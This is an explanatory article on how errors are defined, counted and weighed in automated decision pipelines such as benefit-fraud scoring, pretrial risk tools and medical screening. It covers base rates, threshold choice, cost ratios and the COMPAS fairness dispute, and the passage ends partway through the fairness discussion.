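# False positives, false negatives and missing outcomes in automated decision pipelines

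## What counts as an error in an automated decision, and how are errors counted?

An automated decision system is software that estimates something about a person, such as the chance that a benefit claim is wrong or that a patient has a dangerous infection. An official then acts on the estimate, or a rule converts it into a decision. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, employers and lenders use these systems. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that more than 60% of the US population lives where judges consult a risk assessment tool in pre-trial decisions.

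An automated system makes a false positive when it flags an honest claimant as a suspect, and a false negative when it passes over a dishonest one. The consequences of either mistake depend on what the benefits office does next, which can range from a day's delay to ending a benefit. The office also tends to learn the truth about only some of the people it judged, so its recorded error rates can differ from the real ones.

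### From score to appeal

An imaginary benefit office has 10,000 claimants. A model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claimant is ineligible. The office sets a threshold and flags every claim that scores above it. A flag is also called a positive prediction. An officer investigates each flagged claim, asks the claimant for documents and may suspend payment in the meantime. The officer then restores the payment or stops the benefit, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal.

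This chain is a decision pipeline, a sequence of automated or human stages in which each acts on what the previous one passed on. The enquiry officer or the appeal panel can catch a wrong flag, but neither can catch a missed claim, because an unflagged claim reaches no officer and the claimant has no reason to appeal.

Liu and colleagues give the set-up a compact notation. If $x$ is what the office knows about a claim, $\hat{R}(x)$ the score and $t$ the threshold, the prediction is

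$$\hat{Y} = 1 \text{ if } \hat{R}(x) > t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They use separate letters for the institution's decision ($D$) and the outcome ($Y$). This is useful because a flag and a suspended payment are different events, and a person often decides whether one leads to the other.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a pipeline of this kind for Universal Credit, the benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and payment pauses until the caseworker responds. The caseworker decides whether to pay without seeing the score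 or knowing whether the model or another control produced the referral. Claimants can appeal in the ordinary way, according to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

The department's use of models is changing. On 22 October 2026, Lilian Greenwood told MPs on the department's behalf that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer does not rule out that the advances model is still running, because that model sends requests for review rather than directly for investigation. A month later, the department was testing another model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

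### The label, and who writes it

An office can call a flag wrong only by comparing it with the label, which is the recorded outcome. In a benefit office, a person writes the label following a definition that another person chose, whereas in textbook examples the label is simply the truth.

DWP counts a referral from its advances model as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, according to its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A referral therefore counts as correct even if the caseworker wrongly refuses an honest request. Amsterdam had a similar difficulty with a model it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The label was "investigation worthy", and city officials admitted that their staff could interpret the phrase in different ways, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud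 algorithm*.

Even when the label is a sum of money, someone has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on SNAP, the US food benefit, using the official tolerance for 2024: a payment is in error only if it is more than $56 away from the correct amount. British figures show how much this choice can matter. In Targeted Case Review, officials check Universal Credit claims that simple rules mark as risky. In 2024-25 they found 20% of those claims incorrect, compared with 24% in a random sample. The random exercise counted any discrepancy above 10p, while the targeted reviews looked for larger sums, and the Department for Work and Pensions told the National Audit Office that this made the two percentages hard to compare. That is a fair explanation of why the rules appear to do worse than random selection,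 but it leaves open how well they work.

### Four results, and what each rate is a share of

Put labels aside for a moment and suppose that the truth about all 10,000 claimants is known. Two per cent of them, 200 people, are ineligible. The model misses 10% of the ineligible claimants and flags 5% of the eligible ones. Every claimant falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
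|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Eligible | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Four percentages come out of this table, and each has its own denominator.

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole population that has the condition: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag: 20 of 200, or 10%.
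- The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags: 490 of 9,800, or 5%.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 180 of 670, or 27%.

A system with a 5% false positive rate can be wrong about 73% of the people it flags. The 5% is a share of all eligible people, and the 73% is a share of the much smaller group who are flagged. Which figure matters depends on what a person already knows. A claimant who knows she is eligible faces a 5% chance of an enquiry, while an officer who knows only that a file is flagged should expect a false alarm about three times in four. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) draws the same contrast for hiring, where a qualified applicant cares about the chance that qualified people get the job and the firm cares about the chance that the people it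 hires are qualified.

Mixing up these denominators is common, even among researchers. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) collects published papers that define "false alarm rate" in incompatible ways. Some divide false positives by all flags, and others divide false negatives by all real attacks. In the benefit office, those formulas give 73% and 10%. Other authors use the same phrase for the false positive rate, which is 5%, so readers need the denominator to interpret an error percentage.

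Amsterdam's first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants for investigation. The non-Dutch applicants it flagged wrongly made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, 33.3% of those it flagged and 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation. All three percentages describe the same mistakes, so an official defending the model and a lawyer attacking it could each cite a different one in good faith.

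### The same error rates, a different base rate

If 20% of the office's claimants were ineligible and the same model kept the same two error rates, it would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 ineligible people and 400 of the 8,000 eligible ones. Of its 2,200 flags, 82% would be correct, up from 27% in the earlier population.

The general formula, with $b$ for the base rate, $FNR$ for the false negative rate and $FPR$ for the false positive rate, is

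$$PPV = \frac{b\,(1-FNR)}{b\,(1-FNR) + (1-b)\,FPR}.$$

Before any flag, the odds that a claimant is ineligible are 1 to 49 in the first population and 1 to 4 in the second. A flag multiplies the odds by $(1-FNR)/FPR$, here 0.90/0.05, or 18, so they become 18 to 49 in the first population and 18 to 4 in the second. The flag is equally strong evidence in both populations, and the results differ only because the base rates do. For half the flags to be right at a 2% base rate, the office would need to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 1.8%.

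When the condition is rarer, a much smaller share of flags is correct. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the example of a system that inspects 100,000 buildings, of which 100 are damaged. The system finds 98 of the damaged buildings, but with a 5% false positive rate it also flags 4,995 undamaged ones, so only 1.92% of its flags are correct.

Neither 2% nor 20% is a fanciful figure for a benefit. Specialist teams check samples of British claims each year, and DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) gives the results: 2 in 100 State Pension claims overpaid, and 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims. But an overpaid claimant is not always an ineligible one. Only 7.0% of the Universal Credit reviews found that the claimant did not qualify at all. An office that wanted to find ineligible people, using a model with the error rates above,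 would see about 58% of its flags prove right; an office looking for any overpayment would see more than 80%. (This assumes that the error rates stay put when the definition changes, which they probably would not.)

Training data can make a model's flags look more accurate than they would be in use. Amsterdam built its model from past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process had picked out only about 7% of beneficiaries. The percentages for non-Dutch applicants imply that around 60% of them deserved investigation in the test data. If only 7% did and the model's error rates for that group stayed the same, the share of correct flags would drop from 67% to about 9%. The true figure may be higher than 7%, which counts only the cases caseworkers noticed, but the share of correct flags would still fall.

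Something similar may explain the record of an earlier British system, which selected Housing Benefit claims for review. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two of every three "high risk" cases in the pilot were being paid the wrong amount, compared with one in three after three years of use. Either a lower base rate or a worse model would produce such a fall, and these two figures alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

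An agency can also publish a figure that leaves out the base rate. DWP found its advances model 2.9 times more effective than a random sample, meaning that caseworkers refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as sampled ones. That is a positive predictive value of about 3% if 1 request in 100 is fraudulent, and 58% if 20 in 100 are. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. The department estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, out of £0.8 billion advanced.

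### Moving the threshold

The office can choose the threshold but not the base rate. The scores of eligible and ineligible claimants overlap, because some honest people have odd-looking claims and some dishonest people have tidy ones. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some of each. Suppose the results so far came from a threshold of 0.6, and the office tries two others with the same model on the same 10,000 people. The figures are invented.

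| Threshold | Ineligible, flagged | Ineligible, missed | Eligible, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 192 | 8 | 1,470 | 12% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 finds 60 more ineligible people and sends 392 more eligible people into an enquiry, between six and seven for each ineligible person found. Lowering it again to 0.4 finds only 12 more ineligible people and sends another 980 eligible people into an enquiry, about 82 for each one found. Raising the threshold sends fewer eligible people into an enquiry but misses more ineligible people. To reduce both errors at once, the office needs a model whose scores separate the two groups better.

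Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. At 0.6, the model makes 510 mistakes, so it classifies 94.9% of claimants correctly. A system that flagged nobody would make 200 mistakes and classify 98% correctly.

Liu and colleagues attribute thresholds to an organisation's resources and to how serious the two errors are relative to each other. In the SNAP simulation, only resources set the threshold. There is no fixed cut-off; reviewers start with the case most likely to contain an error and work down the list until staff time runs out. Adding reviewers therefore lowers the threshold, even though no one has decided that a wrong flag now matters less.

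A threshold that is too low can cause a project to fail. When Amsterdam used its model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something was almost the same as when city staff worked without the model. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold and thinks a higher one would have fixed that part of the problem. The city shelved the pilot that November. Other systems miss many true cases and also raise too many alerts, and changing the threshold cannot fix both problems. Liu and colleagues report that an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to warn of a life-threatening condition, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but overwhelmed staff with alerts.

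### When an error becomes a harm

A wrong number in a database harms nobody until someone acts on it. Before its pilot, for example, Amsterdam ran its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. The model produced false positives, but they had no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, a flag from the reweighted model sent the applicant to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the person to a meeting or visit the home.

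A British claimant whose advance request the model wrongly flagged had to find extra evidence and, at the median, was paid one day later than a claimant approved automatically. This is a much smaller burden than a home visit, but a day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they have run out of money.

The same prediction can also lead to different actions. American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Judges consult these scores when deciding whether to jail someone before trial, and the scores also guide who goes into supervised release, a middle course between jail and unconditional freedom. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. A defendant whom the model wrongly flags as likely to miss court might be jailed, electronically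 monitored or offered a counsellor.

Whether a false positive harms or benefits someone depends on what the system is predicting and how the prediction is used. In fraud detection, a flag brings a burden, so a false positive harms an innocent person. Health insurers and hospitals use predictions to choose patients for programmes of extra care. There, a false positive gives a place to someone who did not need it, and a false negative leaves a sick person without help. Studies of hiring and lending also often call the favourable result "positive", but the label depends on how the task is described. The same rejection of a qualified applicant is a false negative if the firm describes the software as a search for qualified people, and a false positive if the firm describes it as a filter for unqualified ones.

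## Why does the same error cost more in one setting than in another?

Delaying an eligible claimant's payment by a day and jailing a harmless defendant for a month are both false positives, but few people would accept the same threshold for both. Once someone has quantified the harm from each kind of error, simple algebra gives the best threshold. Estimating the harm is much harder, and people disagree about who should do it.

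### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose an officer believes that a claimant is ineligible with probability $p$. If the officer flags the claim, the flag is wrong with probability $1-p$, and a wrong flag costs $C_{FP}$. If the officer lets the claim through, that is a mistake with probability $p$, and a miss costs $C_{FN}$. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging then has the lower expected cost when

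$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}.$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the short form above.

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so neither has to be valued in money. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses this 4-to-1 ratio for a missed cancer and an unnecessary invasive procedure. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. It is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad. With a 20% threshold, most of the people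 just above it do not have the condition, but flagging them still does less harm on average than not flagging them. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

The rule works only if $p$ is a well-calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the people given a probability of 20% do have the condition. The imaginary benefit office's scores are not well calibrated, because only 55% of the claimants who scored above 0.8 were ineligible. The office can still apply the rule by using the share of claimants in each score band who were ineligible. Of the 452 claimants who scored between 0.6 and 0.8, 60 (13%) were ineligible. If the office thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 20% and it should not flag that band. If it thinks a miss is ten times as bad, its threshold is 9% and it should flag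 the band. In either case, it should not flag the band from 0.4 to 0.6, where 1.2% were ineligible.

Even a correct decision can do harm. A month in jail harms a defendant whether or not they would have committed a crime. If the month does harm $J$, the crime would do harm $V$, and the defendant would commit it with probability $p$ if released, then jail does less harm on average only when $p > J/V$. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson estimated this ratio by asking people whether they would rather spend a given time in jail or be the victim of a given crime. According to Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which they co-wrote, the typical respondent judged a month in jail to be as bad as a serious assault. By that measure $J = V$, so the harm of a month's detention is offset only if it is certain to prevent a serious assault. The survey leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, and people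 may imagine jail inaccurately, although respondents who had been in jail gave much the same answers as the others.

Cost tables are also easy to get wrong. A well-known German loan dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. Elkan objects that refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the 1 is really a profit that the bank failed to make. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6 (17%) whether the profit is entered as a gain from lending or a loss from refusing. But a bank that entered it as both would count it twice and raise its threshold to 2/7 (29%).

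### Comparing models without agreeing on a ratio

Doctors rarely agree on exactly how much worse one error is than the other, and the best model at one ratio may not be the best at another. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, therefore compares models across a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses prostate biopsies as an example. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

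For each threshold $t$, the method counts the true positives among $n$ patients and subtracts the false positives at the doctor's own exchange rate:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

In their invented example, 10% of the men who might have a biopsy have a dangerous cancer. A test finds 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. With these figures, the formula gives the following net benefits per 100 men, where 3.0 is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies.

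| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies accepted per cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4 | −12.5 | 1.8 |

A doctor who is very worried about missing a cancer should ignore the test and biopsy everyone. Biopsying everyone and following the test break even when the doctor's threshold, the lowest cancer risk at which they would biopsy, is about 7%. Above that, the test is better. A statistical model beats both policies except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues think thresholds that low would be hard to justify for prostate cancer, because the biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. They consider thresholds only up to 20%, since they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Doctors whose thresholds differ between about 3% and 20% can therefore still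 agree on the model.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a single score that averages the cost of errors over an agreed range of ratios, such as the range that thresholds of 5% to 20% imply. The score suits a developer who must choose a model before anyone has set its threshold.

### What makes an error expensive

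A lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money, but a benefit office that wrongly stops a payment loses very little, because the claimant bears the cost. An institution that sets its threshold to minimise its own losses will therefore flag too many people when a wrong flag hurts somebody else.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can reverse it and whether the person can cope until then. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped a welfare payment. New York already repaid recipients who won a later hearing, but the Court reasoned that an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* (1969) describes a mother of four whose benefits were cut off after a false tip from her landlady. In the four months before her hearing,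 the family was evicted and the children fell ill for lack of food, which back pay could not have reversed.

In 1970, welfare recipients gained the right to a hearing before their benefits were ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that right to people receiving disability benefits. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a worker who wrongly lost them to be less desperate than a welfare recipient. It acknowledged that the worker would probably be unable to find even temporary work. It also treated the length of a wrongful loss as part of the harm, and acknowledged that a final decision took more than a year.

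An error does more harm when it repeats. If an officer wrongly flags a claimant for an irregular income, a different officer may not do so at the next review, but a model probably will, because the income is still irregular. A missed overpayment also grows every month until someone finds it.

How much a miss matters depends on how much good a flag would have done. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1 patient in 100. It is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though a heart attack would be just as serious as before.

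The table applies these factors to five settings, where "flag" means a prediction of crime, cancer, fraud, default or abuse.

| | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative | Can anyone undo it? | When does it come to light? | Does it repeat? | Who can least absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial detention | The defendant, who loses liberty | The victim of a new crime | Neither error | A wrongful detention, almost never; a wrongful release, on rearrest | At each new arrest | Defendants with insecure jobs or young children |
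| Cancer screening | The patient, through further tests | The patient, through late treatment | Most patients recover from a biopsy; a late diagnosis can be fatal | A false alarm, within weeks; a miss, after months or years | At each round of screening | Frail patients for a biopsy, younger ones for a miss |
| Benefit fraud | The claimant | The public budget | Back pay restores the money but not a lost home | A false alarm, at the enquiry or on appeal; a miss, at a later check, if ever | At each review, or with each overpayment | Claimants without savings |
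| Lending | The applicant, and the lender through lost profit | The lender, and a borrower left in debt | Partly: another lender may say yes, and the lender may recover some money | A wrong refusal, almost never; a bad loan, when payments stop | At each application, if lenders use similar scores | Applicants with no other source of credit |
| Child protection | The parents and the child | The child | A family can recover from a short enquiry more easily than from a removal; nobody can undo serious abuse | A false alarm, during the enquiry, if it goes well; a miss, sometimes only after an injury | At each new report | The child, in both cases |

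In child protection, the action a flag triggers matters more than whether the family or the state is more important, because false positives and false negatives can both harm the same child. A visit from a social worker harms an innocent family far less than the removal of a child, so the same risk score may need a low threshold for a visit and a much higher one for a removal.

### Who may set the ratio

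The best-known ratio comes from criminal law. In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a cost ratio, this makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal and gives the 91% threshold above. (The number of false acquittals a court should expect for every false conviction also depends on the evidence and on how many defendants are guilty, so it need not be ten.) American courts have used the principle to justify the presumption of innocence and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

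Most Americans do not share Blackstone's view. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) surveyed more than 12,000 people, 63% of whom rated false convictions and false acquittals equally harmful, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*. Taken literally, this view means convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not. In one experiment that Garrett and Mitchell describe, 58% of the mock jurors who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions, on the same evidence. The Wilson Center also reports that a defence lawyer who quoted Blackstone's principle failed to shift jurors already inclined to convict.

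Garrett and Mitchell want courts to protect defendants in ways that do not rely on jurors, such as stricter screening of cases before trial, rather than have the law follow the surveys. Other scholars question the ratio itself. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, Epps (2015) argues that comparing the two errors case by case ignores how the rule changes the whole system, and that the rule could even leave innocent defendants worse off. The philosopher Larry Laudan goes further and treats false acquittals as the bigger problem, though *Reducing Error* (2018) points out that the estimates behind that argument rest on little data.

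Government agencies take a different approach. Officials estimate harms by a published method, and anyone can dispute the figures. This makes the choice visible, but the choice is still political. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that let agencies give more weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes. In February 2025, after a change of president, it withdrew the guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Knowledge of how much a dollar matters to poor households had changed little between the two decisions.

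In an automated system, an official may never decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the popular machine learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default threshold and describes it as probably not the best one for the task. A developer who keeps the default treats the two errors as equally bad, possibly without noticing. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy has the same effect. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They note that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

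Critics conclude that the ratio is a political choice hidden in a technical setting. A programmer has no special authority to make that choice, but leaving the ratio unstated does not avoid it. Anyone can calculate the ratio from the threshold. A threshold $t$ on calibrated probabilities implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm, or 19 times at 5%. An agency could publish that number and defend it. The calculation means less where staff time sets the threshold, as in the SNAP simulation, although someone still decided how many staff to hire. A person who thinks the state may never jail anyone for a crime they have not committed will reject the calculation at any ratio.

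### When an average cost misleads

Costs also differ from case to case within one setting. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. A single threshold based on an average payment would therefore be wrong for both amounts.

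Doctors already make this kind of adjustment for patients. In a lecture reported in UroToday's *AUA 2017* (2017), Vickers suggested accepting 4 unnecessary biopsies for each high-risk cancer found in older men and 20 in younger, healthy men. These ratios correspond to risk thresholds of 20% and about 5%.

With benefits, the difference is often money. Losing $300 for a month is a nuisance to a household with savings and may mean missed rent for one without. A common way to allow for this is to multiply each loss by a weight,

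$$w = \left(\frac{\text{household income}}{\text{median income}}\right)^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* uses a value of 1.0 and cites estimates up to 1.5, though it does so to compare present with future benefits. At 1.0, a loss to a household on a quarter of the median income counts four times as much as the same loss to a household on the median.

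Suppose that half of an office's claimants are poor and half have the median income. A wrongful suspension does 4 units of harm to a poor household and 1 unit to a median-income one, while a miss does 10 units of harm to the public. The average wrongful suspension does 2.5 units of harm, which gives a single threshold of 2.5/12.5, or 20%. Separate thresholds would be 4/14, or 29%, for poor households and 1/11, or 9%, for median-income ones. With the single threshold, the office suspends poor households that have a 25% chance of being ineligible, although suspending them does more expected harm (3 units) than leaving them alone (2.5). It also leaves alone median-income households with a 15% chance, where a suspension would be worthwhile. If $\varepsilon$ were 1.5, the threshold for poor households would be 44%.

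Economists disagree about distributional weights. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that they treat people equally, because a weighted dollar of impact represents the same change in welfare for everyone. *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* replies that the 2023 weights heavily penalised higher-income households and could cause substantial waste when applied to property losses. A benefit office that set separate thresholds for claimants with and without savings would face a similar complaint, since it would treat two claimants differently even if they were equally likely to be ineligible. It would also have to know who has savings.

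A rule written for the typical case can work badly for unusual ones. In *Mathews*, the judges said that procedures should fit "the generality of cases", which leaves little protection for a disabled worker with no other income.

An office can avoid some of this conflict by continuing to pay flagged claimants while it checks their documents. A false positive might then do half a unit of harm to every household, whatever its income, and the threshold would be about 5% for everyone. The office could check more people while harming fewer of them, but it would keep paying ineligible claimants until each check ended and might not recover that money.

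## Can error rates be equal across groups, and would equal rates mean equal harm?

A 5% false positive rate across a population can hide a 3% rate in one ethnic group and a 9% rate in another half its size. To find gaps like this, fairness auditors group people by race, sex or age and compare error rates between the groups.

A system satisfies equalized odds if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion, which requires only that people who deserve the favourable result have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. For a fraud model, those people are the honest claimants, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed both criteria in 2016, called the favourable result "positive", so they defined equal opportunity as equal true positive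 rates.

The error rate an auditor should compare depends on the setting. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, suggest that a bail system might need to equalise only the rate at which it flags harmless defendants, and a loan system only the rate at which it refuses people who would repay.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's reporters had obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag. The table uses the counts in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published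 by ProPublica.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

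Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, largely agreed with ProPublica on the numbers but replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. About 60% of flagged defendants in both groups were arrested again, so a judge could read a flag in much the same way for a Black defendant as for a white one. This criterion, equal positive predictive value, is called predictive parity. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classified as a future criminal.

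ProPublica found that the gap in false positives widened to about three to one when it raised the cut-off from 5, which some critics thought was too low, to 8. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica had applied its two-year follow-up rule to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, which raised the overall rate of reoffending in the dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the two error rates, but it made flags look more reliable than they were. At the corrected base rate, the same error rates imply that about 52% of flags were right, compared with 61% in ProPublica's data.

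A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Police in the United States solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both ProPublica's comparison and Northpointe's could be misleading.

### Why the two criteria conflict

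Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. With $p$ for the base rate, the four quantities in the table always obey

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR).$$

This is the earlier formula for positive predictive value, rearranged.

Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a condition. In both groups, 60% of its flags are correct and it misses 40% of people with the condition. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so the system correctly flags 300 of the 500 people with the condition and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, the base rate is 30%, so it correctly flags 180 of 300 and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%. A person without the condition is more than twice as likely to be flagged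 in the group with the higher base rate, even though the system's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of people with the condition.

In the COMPAS data, if Black defendants had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their higher base rate of reoffending alone would have given them a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping flags equally reliable in both groups, would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

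Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for three things:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, not just overall.
- People with the condition have the same average score, $a$, in both groups.
- People without the condition have the same average score, $b$, in both groups.

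A short calculation shows the problem. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(1-a+b) = b.$$

If two groups have different base rates, the same $a$ and $b$ must solve this equation for two values of $p$. That is possible only if $b=0$ and $a=1$, which means the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

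These results apply to human judges as well as software, but they do not rule out equal error rates. A system can have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. If the base rate were 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, 75% of its flags would be right in the first group and 56% in the second. An officer who treated all flags alike would be wrong about flagged people much more often in the second group.

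### What it costs to equalise

The usual way to equalise error rates is to set a different threshold for each group, sometimes with decisions made partly at random for people near it. How much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates depends on the data. Zafar and colleagues made equal error rates a requirement during training and found that the loss was often small. But when Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, adjusted thresholds after training on four prediction tasks from US census data, including income and employment, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex.

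That is a bad result for the people the adjustment was meant to help. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off lose and nobody gains. Part of the loss comes from using plain accuracy, which favours models that guess the more common outcome. On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, the whole population lost 5.7 points and the worst-served group lost 3.2. Tomar also compared many racial groups at once, and matching many groups is harder than matching two.

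### Does a gap show that a system is unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think error rates are the wrong thing to compare. They would set one threshold for everyone, so that two people with the same risk get the same decision whatever their group. This generally produces unequal error rates, because the rates also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold.

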